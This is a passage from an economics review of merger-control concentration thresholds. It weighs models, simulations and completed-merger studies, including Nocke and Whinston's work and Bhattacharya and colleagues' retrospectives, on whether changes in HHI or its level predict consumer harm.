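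Suppose two of these mergers would lower prices by the same amount. In this model, both must then reduce unit costs by the same amount, measured from the acquired rival's old cost. The merger with the larger rival applies that saving to more output, so it is more profitable and firms prefer it, even though consumers would benefit equally from either. Firms will therefore always propose the larger merger when it is better for consumers than the smaller one, and sometimes when it is worse.

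Suppose an authority that approves every merger that does not harm consumers begins to require a consumer gain of at least, say, 0.01 from the largest merger. The only additional mergers it blocks are those that would have benefited consumers by less than 0.01. When it blocks one, the firms turn to their next most profitable option, whose average gain to consumers remains well above zero however small the extra requirement is. A small extra requirement therefore helps consumers on average.

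Nocke and Whinston extend this argument. They show that the best policy sets the minimum consumer gain at zero for a merger with the smallest rival, raises it with the rival's size, and may block the largest mergers altogether. Because the same firm takes part in every possible merger, ranking the mergers by the rival's size gives the same order as ranking them by the change in HHI.

In a draft of the same paper, Nocke and Whinston (2011) worked out an example in which the acquirer has 25 percent of the market and its three rivals have 12.5, 25 and 37.5 percent. The possible mergers would raise the HHI by 625, 1,250 and 1,875 points, and each has a 75 percent chance of being feasible. The table compares two policies with an ideal one, under which the authority knows all the firms' options and picks the option that is best for consumers.

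| Large cost savings | Rise in consumer surplus under the ideal policy | Share achieved by approving every merger that does not harm consumers | Share achieved by demanding more of larger mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 6.44% | 79.8% | 90.3% |
| Less rare | 9.55% | 87.3% | 92.1% |
| As likely as small ones | 18.15% | 93.7% | 94.1% |

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. When large savings are rare, holding larger mergers to a stricter standard increases consumer surplus by about 0.7 percent (10.5 percent of 6.44 percent). When large savings are as likely as small ones, the stricter standard increases it by less than 0.1 percent.

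This supports a burden of proof that rises with the change in HHI rather than an automatic ban, since the authority in the model still examines each merger's savings. Even a single cut-off for each rival may not be best. In another of Nocke and Whinston's examples, the authority should approve a large merger with modest savings but reject the same merger with somewhat greater savings. With the greater savings, the large merger would be so profitable that the firms would always choose it over a smaller merger that is better for consumers on average. With modest savings, they would propose the large merger only when the smaller one had turned out to be poor.

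The same economists had earlier found a good case for judging mergers one at a time. *Dynamic Merger Review* (Nocke and Whinston, 2010) models firms that propose mergers over time and shows that the authority can often do no better than approve each merger that does not harm consumers in the current market. This result depends on the possible mergers involving separate sets of firms, so that one merger does not rule out another. This is unlikely in a small industry. For example, four firms can form six pairs, and each pair shares a member with four of the other five.

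### Counting the errors

A fixed rule may be worthwhile even if it doesn't change which mergers firms propose, because reviews cost money and reviewers make mistakes. Suppose 100 mergers cross a threshold. Sixty would do harm worth 10 each, and 40 would bring gains worth 4 each. If the authority blocks them all, society loses gains worth 160. If it reviews each merger and is right 80 percent of the time, it lets through 12 harmful mergers, which costs 120, and blocks 8 beneficial ones, which costs 32. The reviews themselves cost 2 each, which brings the total to 352. Blocking everything is much cheaper only because of the cost of reviewing, since with free reviews the total would be 152, slightly less than the cost of the ban.

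Now suppose only 20 of the 100 would do harm. Blocking all 100 loses 80 gains, worth 320 in total. Reviewing all 100 loses 40 from 4 missed harms, 64 from 16 lost gains and 200 from the reviews themselves. The total is 304, so the review now loses less than the ban.

| Policy | Total cost if 60 are harmful | Total cost if 20 are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Block all | 160 | 320 |
| Review each | 352 | 304 |
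| Allow all | 600 | 200 |

Allowing every merger is cheaper still in the second case. If review costs 2 per case, it is never the cheapest of the three policies. Allowing every merger is cheapest if fewer than about 29 of the 100 are harmful, and blocking every merger is cheapest if more are. If review cost 1 per case, it would be cheapest when between 21 and 42 are harmful.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the authority reviews only the mergers that companies defend. This costs less than reviewing every merger and still allows some beneficial ones. How well it works depends on whether companies with beneficial mergers are the ones that find a defence worth paying for.

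### The price of a fixed number

The proportion of harmful mergers can change after lawmakers have set the threshold. If it became easier for new competitors to enter the market, the number of harmful mergers might fall from 60 out of 100 to 20, and the ban would block twice as many harmless ones. An authority with discretion could respond at once, while one that had bound itself would have to keep blocking mergers it knew to be harmless. Besanko and Spulber quote a warning in merger guidelines against "mechanical application" of the guidelines' standards, because the same standards had to cover varied circumstances.

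A threshold may also be wrong from the start. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines*, recalls a 1966 case in which the US Supreme Court condemned a merger between grocery chains with 4.7 and 4.2 percent of a market. The merger raised the HHI by 39 points in a market where it was only about 300. Hovenkamp calls such early thresholds "stabs in the dark" and notes that no later merger guidelines have followed them. In his view, courts should treat statements about harmful levels of concentration as claims of fact that new evidence can revise, unless a statute or the Supreme Court makes them law. This would make the presumption more accurate but weaken it as a commitment.

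Lawmakers can prepare for some changes by fixing a formula instead of a number, as Congress did when it tied the reporting thresholds to gross national product. A formula can still produce the wrong threshold if conditions change in a way its drafters did not expect.

A published threshold also lets companies work out how far a deal can go without triggering it. Two firms with 7 percent of a market each can merge and add 98 points to the HHI, just too few to trigger the 2023 presumption. Companies may alter a deal to stay below a threshold, and researchers have found signs that some do so to avoid reporting. This can be good if the change also removes the harm, as it may when a supermarket chain sells the stores where it competes with its target. The threshold fails if the company changes only what the authority measures, for example by restructuring a payment so that less of it counts towards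 the deal's value.

### Four tests of a real precommitment

A published number may bind an authority tightly or hardly at all, depending on the law around it. The bet in Schelling's story would be useless if the seller could not see it. Similarly, the companies and the authority must both be able to observe the measure a trigger is based on. They can usually work out a deal's value from the contract and the accounts, but its effect on the HHI is open to dispute.

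The consequence should also follow without the authority exercising further discretion. The reporting duty works this way, but the structural presumption applies only after an agency decides to sue, and the agencies have let some mergers above the HHI thresholds proceed.

Exceptions need to be narrow, or they will restore the discretion the authority gave up. The exemptions from reporting cover defined categories of deal, whereas companies can rebut the structural presumption with any evidence that persuades the court.

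Finally, the number must be hard to change. If an authority can rewrite a threshold whenever it becomes inconvenient, companies will expect it to do so, and the threshold will have little influence on which deals they propose. By this measure the reporting thresholds are a much firmer commitment than the HHI thresholds, because the agencies can rewrite the HHI thresholds themselves, while only Congress can change the reporting thresholds beyond the yearly adjustment.

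## Models and simulations of whether concentration predicts harm

Binding an authority to a threshold makes sense only if mergers that cross it usually do harm. The US presumption depends mainly on two figures, the HHI after a merger and the change in it that the merger causes. According to Nocke and Whinston, the agencies never set out an economic basis for the numbers they chose in 1968, 1982 or 2010.

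In their 2022 paper on concentration thresholds, Nocke and Whinston tested both figures by calculating how much a merger would have to cut the firms' costs to leave consumers no worse off. The larger the required saving, the less likely a merger is to achieve it. They considered only unilateral effects, meaning price rises the merged firm would find profitable without cooperation from its rivals.

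### The saving that keeps the price from rising

Their simplest case uses the same kind of competition as their 2013 paper, known as the Cournot model, in which firms choose how much of an identical product to make. Let *P* be the price, *c* a firm's cost per unit, *s* its market share as a fraction, and *e* the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. An extra unit earns the firm *P* − *c* but slightly lowers the price of everything else it sells. The firm expands until the two effects balance, which happens when

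(*P* − *c*) ÷ *P* = *s* ÷ *e*

Now suppose two firms merge, each with share *s* and cost *c*. If the price is to stay the same, rivals will produce what they did before, so the merged firm must choose to supply the full 2*s*. By the same formula, its margin must then be 2*s* ÷ *e*, twice the old one. Since the price has not moved, its unit cost must have fallen by the whole of the old margin, *P* − *c*. As a proportion of the old cost, the required saving is

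(*P* − *c*) ÷ *c* = *s* ÷ (*e* − *s*)

With shares as fractions, the change in HHI is 2*s*², so *s* is the square root of half the change. The required saving therefore depends on the change in HHI and the elasticity of demand, but not on the level of HHI.

A change of 100 points is 0.01 on the fractional scale, so *s* = √0.005 = 0.0707, or about 7.1 percent for each firm. If *e* is 1.5, the required saving is 0.0707 ÷ 1.4293, or about 5 percent. At a price of $100, each firm's unit cost would be $95.29 before the merger and would have to fall to $90.57.

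Nocke and Whinston calculated the largest change in HHI that would leave consumers unharmed for various savings and elasticities:

| Elasticity of demand | 1% saving | 3% saving | 5% saving | 10% saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 17 | 45 | 165 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 38 | 102 | 372 |
| 2 | 8 | 68 | 181 | 661 |
| 2.5 | 12 | 106 | 283 | 1,033 |

With an elasticity of 1.5 and a saving of 3 percent, the limit is 38 points, close to the Justice Department's 1968 schedule.

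If the elasticity is 1.5, a merger of two 10 percent firms would need a saving of 0.1 ÷ 1.4, or 7.1 percent, in both the six-firm market and a market of ten equal firms. The HHI after the merger, though, would be 2,050 in the first market and 1,200 in the second, so the 2023 guidelines presume harm only in the first. The level of the HHI could still matter indirectly if demand were usually less elastic in concentrated markets, but Nocke and Whinston find no clear theoretical reason to expect that.

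When the merging firms differ in size, the percentage saving they need no longer depends only on the change in HHI. Firms with 20 and 5 percent of the market also add 200 points, but need to save only 6.0 percent. The two mergers still need the same saving in dollars. Nocke and Whinston's equations imply that the total saving needed, at the firms' existing output, is the change in HHI (as a fraction) times the market's revenue, divided by the elasticity. In a $2 billion market, that is about $27 million a year for either merger.

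Many firms sell distinct products and compete on price instead. Nocke and Whinston examined two standard models of such competition, logit and CES, which are named for their mathematical form of demand. The required saving again depends on the merging firms' shares and not on how the rest of the market is divided, but a given saving offsets a larger merger. With typical values, a 3 percent saving offsets a change of 187 points in the logit model and 242 in the CES model. A threshold of 100 points therefore corresponds to a saving of about 5 percent if firms compete as in the Cournot example, but only about 2 percent under logit demand.

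Koh (2024), in *Concentration-Based Inference for Evaluating Horizontal Mergers*, started from the opposite end and estimated how much consumers lose if a merger saves nothing. For logit demand and firms with one product each, the approximate loss is

(*N* ÷ *α*) × change in HHI ÷ [(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

where *N* is the number of potential customers, *α* measures how strongly they respond to price, and *a* and *b* are the merging firms' shares. The level of the HHI is absent here too. But two mergers with the same change can do different amounts of harm. Firms with 50 and 2 percent add 200 points, like two firms with 10 percent each, yet by this formula their merger costs consumers about 65 percent more.

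### Simulated mergers between brewers

These models assume simple patterns of demand, so Nocke and Whinston also simulated mergers in the US beer industry. They used Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg's earlier estimates of brewers' costs and of how customers choose among the leading brands. The estimates cover five brewers in 39 local markets, and the ten possible pairs of brewers gave 390 hypothetical local mergers. Starting from conditions in January 2005, Nocke and Whinston calculated the prices each merger would produce at different levels of cost savings, and found the saving that would leave consumers neither better nor worse off.

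They then compared the required savings with the two HHI figures. An extra 100 points of change raised the required saving by 2.4 or 3.2 percentage points, depending on which version of the demand estimates they used. Raising the level by 1,000 points, with the change held constant, moved the required saving by at most 0.35 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they used a more flexible equation, the level did matter, but not in a consistent direction.

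If mergers typically save 3 percent, consumers start to lose once the change in HHI exceeds a figure somewhere between 150 and 200. Nocke and Whinston also looked for the best simple cut-off, under which an authority approves every merger below a certain change and rejects the rest. At savings of 3 percent it lay between 113 and 181 points, depending on the demand estimates and on whether they measured shares by volume or revenue. The cut-offs by volume were:

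| Assumed saving | First version of demand | Second version of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 37 | 24 |
| 2% | 103 | 103 |
| 3% | 163 | 113 |
| 4% | 210 | 184 |
| 5% | 269 | 206 |

To compare these cut-offs with the 1982 and 2010 guidelines, they assumed the agencies would approve mergers in the safe harbours, block those presumed harmful, and decide correctly three times out of four in between. The simple cut-off did nearly as well as an ideal policy that approved only the mergers that helped consumers. The 1982 and 2010 thresholds produced no overall gain for consumers until savings reached 5 percent. Below that, the 1982 thresholds did better than the 2010 ones, and the 1968 schedule did better still if savings were about 3 percent or less.

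The 2010 thresholds failed mainly by missing harmful mergers. At savings of 3 percent, at least 98 percent of the mergers the agencies would have presumed harmful did harm consumers, but so did 63 to 68 percent of those in the safe harbour for markets with an HHI below 1,500. At savings of 5 percent, the safe-harbour share fell to between 24 and 37 percent.

The comparison is biased towards the simple cut-off, because Nocke and Whinston fitted it to the same 390 mergers they then used to score it. They point out that these mergers may not resemble the ones firms would propose. The result that the change in concentration matters much more than its level doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off, but it comes from a single industry.

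### The 2023 thresholds in simulated markets

In *The structural presumption in the 2023 US Merger Guidelines*, the economic consultants Wohlleben and Bernardini (2025) tested the current thresholds on a much wider range of markets, all simulated. They generated 30,000 markets with four to nine firms each, basing the spread of firm sizes on mergers notified to the European Commission between 1998 and 2018. For each market, they randomly chose two firms to merge, the elasticity of demand (from 0.1 to 2.5), one firm's profit margin (from 25 to 75 percent) and the merger's cost saving (from 0 to 5 percent). They then used standard models of competition to calculate the merger's effect on the average price.

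They counted a false positive when a threshold flagged a merger that lowered the price, and a false negative when it missed one that raised the price by 2 percent or more. They counted mergers with smaller price rises as neither, reasoning that agencies with limited budgets would not pursue them. The table gives false positives as a percentage of all mergers that lowered prices, and false negatives as a percentage of all mergers that raised them by at least 2 percent.

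| Threshold | False positives, logit | False negatives, logit | False positives, Cournot | False negatives, Cournot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidelines | 14.5% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| 2023 guidelines | 53.1% | 0.03% | 29.6% | 1.1% |
| Change above 200, any level | 32.8% | 0% | 8.1% | 0.9% |

The 2023 thresholds missed almost no harmful mergers but flagged more than half of the beneficial ones under logit demand. They flagged 78 percent of all simulated mergers, compared with 38.5 percent for the 2010 thresholds. The mergers that only the 2023 thresholds flagged raised prices by 1 to 2 percent on average. A rule based only on the change in concentration missed fewer harmful mergers and flagged fewer beneficial ones than the 2023 guidelines, and Wohlleben and Bernardini recommend that the agencies consider such a rule.

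But their alternative both drops the 2023 guidelines' condition on the level and doubles the required change from 100 to 200. Comparing it with the 2010 guidelines better isolates the effect of the level, because those also required a change of 200. In that comparison, dropping the condition on the level eliminated the false negatives under logit demand but more than doubled the false positives. Which rule is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. A false positive in this study is only a merger that the agencies examine further, which is much less serious than blocking it.

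Nocke and Whinston thought the 2010 thresholds were probably too lax, while Wohlleben and Bernardini object that the stricter 2023 thresholds catch too much. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from what they count as harm. Nocke and Whinston count any loss to consumers, while Wohlleben and Bernardini ignore price rises below 2 percent. The 200-point figure in their alternative rule was also only an illustration.

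### Concentration that comes from efficiency

Demsetz (1973) argued in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* that an industry may become concentrated because some firms are better than others. As Essential Scholars (2023) explain the argument, firms that lower their costs or improve their products earn higher profits even under competition, and they also grow, so high profits and high concentration appear together. If concentration instead let every firm charge more, small firms should profit as well. Demsetz found that large firms earned more in concentrated industries but small firms did not.

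In a Cournot model, rising concentration can accompany either a lower or a higher price. Two firms each have a unit cost of $40, and the price in dollars is 100 minus total output. Each produces 20 units, the price is $60 and the HHI is 5,000. If one firm then cuts its cost to $10, it expands to 40 units while its rival shrinks to 10. The HHI rises to 6,800, but the price falls to $50. The efficient firm's profit grows from $400 to $1,600 and its rival's drops to $100. If the two firms had merged instead, with costs still at $40, the HHI would have risen to 10,000 and the price to $70.

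*Productivity, Prices, and Concentration in Manufacturing* (Peltzman, 2022) found a similar pattern in US manufacturing from 1982 to 2012. High and rising concentration was associated with faster productivity growth, and profit margins widened mainly because of productivity gains, not higher prices. Peltzman concluded that tougher antitrust policy might sacrifice productivity without helping consumers.

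This is good evidence against treating a high HHI as harmful in itself. It is less persuasive against a threshold for mergers, because merging firms gain share by combining their existing shares, whether or not either is more efficient than its rivals. Demsetz's argument gives another reason to look at how much a merger changes the HHI and to put less weight on its level.

A merger can also make firms more efficient, which the HHI does not measure. Dunaway, Espinola-Arredondo and Munoz-Garcia argue that screens based on the change in HHI reject many mergers whose savings would benefit consumers. They cite research that found efficiency gains from mergers of Italian banks and US power plants. In Nocke and Whinston's framework, larger typical savings would justify a higher threshold. At an elasticity of 1.5, for example, a 10 percent saving would justify a threshold of 372 points.

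The disagreement is therefore largely about how common large savings are, and Nocke and Whinston found little solid evidence on that. One study of US manufacturing found no productivity improvement at merged plants, and another found no cost reductions after mergers between hospitals in the same area. In ready-mix concrete, acquired plants became about 6 percent more productive, which Nocke and Whinston convert to roughly 3 percent for the average merger as a whole. They consider savings of 5 percent or more unlikely in a typical merger, but say the question needs better data.

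The two-firm example also shows why economists distrust studies that only compare prices with HHIs across markets. Someone who observed the market before and after the cost reduction would see the price fall as the HHI rose, and might conclude that concentration lowers prices. Miller, Berry and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the misuse of regressions of price on the HHI in merger review* that demand, costs and other features of a market determine both price and HHI, so a statistical relationship between the two does not show what a merger would do to prices. Miller and colleagues nevertheless consider the legal presumption consistent with economic theory.

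Merger simulations avoid this problem because they change the ownership of two firms while holding demand and costs constant, apart from any assumed savings. But they depend on assumptions about how firms compete. Studies of completed mergers can check those assumptions. *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) found that price changes after US retail mergers were correlated with the guidelines' screens.

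### Tacit coordination and the case for the level

All the results so far concern a merged firm that acts alone. Rivals in a concentrated market may also keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut, which economists call tacit coordination. Nocke and Whinston accept that tacit coordination could justify a condition on the level of the HHI, since in the simplest models it becomes possible only above a critical level of concentration. But they know of no general result that links the level of the HHI to the savings needed to protect consumers from coordination.

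Wohlleben and Bernardini tested the idea on their simulated markets. In their model, a firm earns a profit of *C* in each period while everyone coordinates. If it undercuts the others it earns a larger profit, *D*, once. After that, coordination collapses and it earns the competitive profit, *F*, in every later period. If a dollar next period is worth *d* dollars today, the firm keeps coordinating when

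*C* ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ *D* + *dF* ÷ (1 − *d*)

which simplifies to *d* ≥ (*D* − *C*) ÷ (*D* − *F*). Suppose *C* is 10, *D* is 16 and *F* is 6. The firm will coordinate if *d* is at least 0.6. Now two of its rivals merge, which softens ordinary competition and raises *F* to 8. A collapse of coordination has become less costly for the firm, so *d* must be at least 0.75.

The merging firms, by contrast, generally become more willing to coordinate. Coordination requires every firm to take part, so the overall effect depends on which firms were the most reluctant before the merger. In the simulations, most mergers made coordination harder to sustain. The main exceptions were mergers between small firms that had little effect on the HHI. A concentration threshold is least likely to catch these mergers. Wohlleben and Bernardini add that coordination is generally easier among firms of similar size, whereas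 the HHI rises as sizes become more unequal.

These findings depend on one model, in which a single price cut ends coordination forever. The model also covers only firms' incentives. Reaching an understanding and noticing when someone breaks it may well be easier with three firms than with eight, and the model leaves this out. The simulations therefore weaken the argument that coordination justifies the current thresholds, but they do not rule out some role for the level of concentration.

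Nocke and Whinston looked for other reasons to use the level of HHI. An authority might want to stop only mergers that do substantial damage, and in the Cournot model a merger with insufficient cost savings does more damage when there are fewer rivals to replace the lost output. They tested this idea on the beer data by counting only losses of more than 5 percent of consumer surplus, and the level mattered in one version of the demand estimates but not the other. An authority with a small budget might instead pursue the mergers that cost consumers most in total. The change in HHI and the size of the market predicted those losses, and the level added nothing significant.

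### Entry, innovation and the boundaries of the market

The simulations leave out new entrants and rivals that adapt their products, either of which could justify a higher threshold. Nocke and Whinston allow for this when they conclude that the 2010 thresholds were probably too lax, but they see no reason why either factor would favour using the level of concentration.

Innovation is harder to include in these models because they compare prices for products that already exist. *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines* (Shapiro, 2024) notes that an established company often profits more by buying a potential rival than by competing with it. A company that has not yet entered a market has no share of it, so a merger between it and a company already there adds 2 × *s* × 0 = 0 points. For example, when Meta bought the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app with 82 percent of its market, the FTC objected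 that Meta might otherwise have launched a competing app. The court rejected that argument on the facts, but no threshold based on current shares could have flagged the deal.

The market definition affects the simulated thresholds as well as the shares. In the Cournot model, the saving needed by two equal firms depends only on their profit margin, which equals market share divided by the elasticity of demand (*s* ÷ *e*) and does not change when an analyst redraws the market. Suppose each firm has 10 percent of a market with an elasticity of 2. The margin is 5 percent, the required saving is about 5.3 percent and the merger adds 200 points. If the market is defined twice as broadly, each firm has 5 percent. Demand would normally be less elastic, because customers have fewer alternatives outside the broader market. If the elasticity is 1, the margin and the required saving stay the same, but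 the merger adds only 50 points.

Nocke and Whinston calibrated their thresholds for the fairly broad markets that US agencies usually allege in court, such as "beer" in at least four cases since 2008. The guidelines' own method, the hypothetical monopolist test, often allows much narrower markets. Nocke and Whinston applied this test to their models in the *Online Appendix* and found that, at ordinary elasticities, the two merging firms' products could form a market by themselves. With markets defined that narrowly, almost any merger between competitors would be a merger to monopoly, with an HHI of 10,000.

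## Studies of completed mergers

A merger retrospective measures how prices, quality or choice changed after a completed merger, whereas a simulation predicts a merger's effects. Prices also change for other reasons, so the researcher has to estimate what they would have been without the merger.

### How a retrospective works

Many studies use a comparison group. Suppose two soup makers merge, and over the next two years their prices rise by 6 percent in cities where both had large sales. In cities where they sold very little, soup prices rise by 4 percent because cans cost more. The merger's estimated effect is the difference, 2 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if prices in both groups of cities would have risen by the same percentage without the merger, and if the merger did not affect prices in the comparison cities.

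The merger often affects prices in the comparison cities too. A firm that sets one price for a whole region raises it in those cities as well, so subtracting their price change hides part of the increase. Rivals' products also make a poor comparison group, because rivals tend to raise their prices when the merged firm does. In their study of US consumer goods, Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore relied mainly on each product's own history. They estimated a trend from 24 months of prices before a merger, allowing for season and city, and compared prices over the following 24 months with that trend. This method attributes to the merger any price change that had another cause but happened at the same time. They found that prices followed the trend before the merger and changed quickly afterwards, which makes a coincidence less likely.

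The results of these studies depend as much on which mergers are chosen as on the method. Ashenfelter and Hosken (2008), in *The Effect of Mergers on Consumer Prices*, picked five consumer-goods mergers that had looked most troubling for the agencies. Four of the five led to some price increases. They presented their results as an upper bound on the likely effect of completed mergers, since an ordinary merger would probably do less harm.

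### Kwoka's collection of studies

The economist John Kwoka collected published retrospectives in a 2015 book, *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, and found an average price increase of about 7.2 percent. He concluded that US agencies allowed far too many harmful mergers and accepted remedies that did not work. Kwoka's *Structural presumption in U.S. merger control policy would strengthen modern antitrust enforcement* also supports wider use of the presumption. This average is evidence that harmful mergers passed review, but it cannot by itself show where to set a threshold, because it combines mergers with very different effects on concentration.

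Vita and Osinski, economists at the FTC, one of the agencies Kwoka had criticised, disputed the book. Their paper, *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, examined the database behind his average. According to a later rejoinder, *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2018), they argued that the sample had serious flaws in its size, construction and composition. In the exchange that followed, the two sides also disagreed about a chapter on studies that pool many mergers. The FTC economists had left it out, noting that Kwoka himself wrote that such studies cannot be matched to individual agency decisions.

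In response to the charge that researchers study unusual mergers, Kwoka argued that published studies may concentrate on deals that attracted attention because the agencies nearly challenged them. If so, the 7.2 percent figure overstates the effect of a typical merger but is informative about the most harmful mergers the agencies were willing to allow. This reasonably defends his criticism of the agencies, but it depends on how researchers chose their cases, which nobody recorded.

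Economists still disagree about what this kind of evidence means for policy. Lancieri and Valletti, writing in ProMarket, want strong presumptions and cite a review of mergers that authorities had examined and approved, in which almost half of the analyses found price increases. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, see no basis in the evidence on mergers for dramatic policy changes.

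### Packaged goods in US shops

Bhattacharya and colleagues studied every deal above $280 million between 2006 and 2017 in which both companies sold competing packaged goods through US retailers, rather than choosing mergers by reputation. They treated each product market, such as canned soup, as a separate merger. The final paper covers 47 deals and 129 product markets. The average price effect was between −0.6 and 1.0 percent, depending on the method. The effects of individual mergers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points.

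Their December 2023 working paper compares price changes with the 2010 thresholds, using a slightly different sample in which the average change is higher, at 1.5 percent. It also estimates a model of all proposed mergers, including ten that the agencies had blocked or required the companies to modify. In the model, price effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points and a centre that depends on where the merger falls under the guidelines. The last two columns of the table are calculated from that curve.

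| Position under the 2010 guidelines | Average price effect | Share that raise prices | Share that raise prices by more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | 0.7% | 55% | 24% |
| Between the two | 3.0% | 69% | 37% |
| Presumed harmful | 6.1% | 84% | 57% |

By these estimates, about one in six of the mergers that the 2010 presumption caught would not have raised prices. The safe harbour performed worse, since more than half of the mergers in it raised prices, and about a quarter did so by more than 5 percent. These percentages are rough. The difference in average effect between the safe harbour and the presumption could plausibly be from 2 to 9 points, and the final paper's lower price effects would probably reduce the shares in all three rows.

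The 2023 guidelines extended the presumption to many mergers that raise the HHI by 100 to 200 points. Among completed mergers, those in this range had price effects about 2 percentage points higher than mergers with smaller HHI changes, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. For mergers that raised the HHI by more than 200 points, the difference was 4.7 percentage points and much clearer. The final paper also found larger price increases where the merging firms had a larger market share, which gives some support to the 2023 market-share test.

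Harmless mergers can offset harmful ones in an average, so an average effect near zero does not mean that enforcement is strict. A better measure of strictness is the largest expected price increase that the agencies would accept. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated it with a model in which an agency makes an uncertain forecast of each merger's effect and challenges the merger if the forecast exceeds a limit. In the final paper, they estimate the limit at 4.8 to 6.3 percent. No agency has announced such a limit, so companies cannot look it up as they can an HHI threshold.

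The December 2023 version estimated the limit at 8 to 9 percent. In that version, lowering the limit to 5 percent would nearly triple the number of challenges and reduce the average price effect by about 1 percentage point, while blocking almost no additional mergers that would have lowered prices. At a limit of zero, the agencies would challenge almost two-thirds of proposed mergers, and 15 percent of those they blocked would have lowered prices. The final estimates imply that the agencies' limit was already close to 5 percent, but the paper still finds that a stricter limit would stop more harmful mergers and create much more work for the agencies.

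### Hospitals and airlines

The FTC challenged far fewer hospital mergers than its own screening tools identified as harmful. *Is There Too Little Antitrust Enforcement in the US Hospital Sector?* (Brot, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) applied those tools to US hospital mergers from 2002 to 2020. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, the tools flagged 238 of 1,164 mergers. The FTC took action against 13, so at least 225 flagged mergers went unchallenged. Between 2010 and 2015, flagged mergers raised prices by more than 5 percent.

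A presumption that applied automatically would therefore have caught many mergers that the FTC let through. Some of them may have been harmless, since an average price increase of 5 percent could include many mergers that raised no prices. The reporting duty also covered only about half of the flagged mergers, so the FTC had to find out about the rest some other way.

The study puts the added spending at $204 million a year, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The FTC's antitrust budget averaged $136 million a year over the same period, and the researchers suspect that lack of money explains much of the inaction. Price increases were larger in rural and poorer areas, probably because fewer independent clinics there compete with hospitals for outpatients.

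Some of the harm also fell outside the hospital market. In *Who Pays for Rising Health Care Prices?*, Brot, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used hospital mergers to trace how higher prices affected employers outside the health sector, who pay for their workers' health insurance. These employers cut their payrolls by more than a dollar for each dollar of added cost, and employed fewer people.

Airline mergers had less consistent effects. *Bridging Quasi-Experimental and Structural Approaches for Robust Evaluation of US Airline Mergers* (2025) compared four ways of estimating them. For Delta's merger with Northwest and American's with US Airways, the estimated price effects were small and imprecise. For Southwest's merger with AirTran, all four methods produced estimates of a price increase, although its size varied. That merger also had the largest estimated increase in costs, and a concentration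 threshold cannot predict a price increase that comes from higher costs.

### What completed mergers leave out

A retrospective study can include a merger only if companies propose it, the authorities allow it and a researcher chooses to study it. Studying every large merger in a sector removes the bias from the researcher's choice but not from the other two steps. Mergers in highly concentrated markets may be more likely to gain approval when the companies promise large savings. If so, the completed mergers are less harmful than the blocked ones would have been, and studying only completed mergers makes a concentration threshold look less useful than it is.

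In the consumer-goods study, a 100-point larger change in HHI went with a price effect about 0.5 points higher among completed mergers, compared with about 0.7 points higher in the model of all proposed mergers. The model still cannot include mergers that companies never proposed because they expected a challenge.

The evidence also comes from a few industries, mostly consumer goods, hospitals, airlines, banks and fuel. A retrospective needs several years of price records for roughly the same product. Retrospectives are much harder where companies replace their products every few months, because a price change may reflect a better product.

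A merger can also do harm that prices don't show. In the working paper, the merged firms hardly changed their own prices on average, but they sold 7.1 percent less and offered 4.4 percent fewer brands nationally. In *Product Repositioning by Merging Firms*, Atalay, Sorensen and colleagues found that, across 66 consumer-goods mergers, the merged firms offered fewer products on net and their remaining products were more alike. A shopper whose preferred brand disappears may be worse off even if every other price stays the same. Neither study can count products that the firms would have developed if they had remained rivals.

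The researchers also had to define markets without the evidence available in a real case. Bhattacharya and colleagues used a data company's product categories and metropolitan areas, which they found broadly similar to the markets that US agencies have alleged. A court might still have defined some of these markets differently.

### Where the evidence meets the simulations

Researchers can test merger simulations by comparing predicted price changes with those that followed completed mergers. Weinberg and Hosken (2008) simulated two mergers using pre-merger data. The simulations typically predicted a larger price increase for the merger that was harmless than for the one that raised prices. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) covered 101 consumer-goods mergers. Its simulations usually predicted larger price changes than occurred, but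 they were better than the structural presumptions at identifying mergers with large price changes.

Merger simulations may be least accurate in markets that come close to monopoly. For one merger examined in *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025), a standard simulation predicted an average price increase of 6.7 percent, mainly because it predicted increases of up to 40 percent in a few such markets. A more flexible model predicted an average of 2.2 percent and came much closer to the actual prices. If standard models generally exaggerate price increases, Wohlleben and Bernardini's simulations counted some harmless mergers as harmful and understated how many false positives strict thresholds would produce. But completed mergers may have had unusually large cost savings, which would make simulations look less accurate than they are.

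Larger changes in HHI are associated with more harm in both simulations and retrospectives, but the findings on the level of HHI differ. In the simulated beer mergers, the level added almost nothing to the prediction of harm once the change was known. Across the completed consumer-goods mergers, a higher level was associated with smaller price increases, probably in part because the agencies allowed only the safer mergers in concentrated markets. This relationship was weaker but still negative in the model of all proposed mergers.

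Comparing cities within the same merger gives a different result. Bhattacharya and colleagues measured how much more the merging firms' prices rose in each group of cities than in cities with an HHI below 1,500 and a change below 100:

| HHI in the city after the merger | Change below 100 | Change of 100 to 200 | Change above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,500 | – | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,500 to 2,500 | 1.0 points | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |
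| Above 2,500 | 2.3 points | 2.2 points | 2.9 points |

In this comparison, prices did rise more in more concentrated cities, even where the merger barely changed concentration. Tacit coordination could explain this, and most of the simulations leave it out. Other differences between the cities could also explain it, because the comparison holds only the merger constant. For example, shoppers in the concentrated cities might be less sensitive to price.

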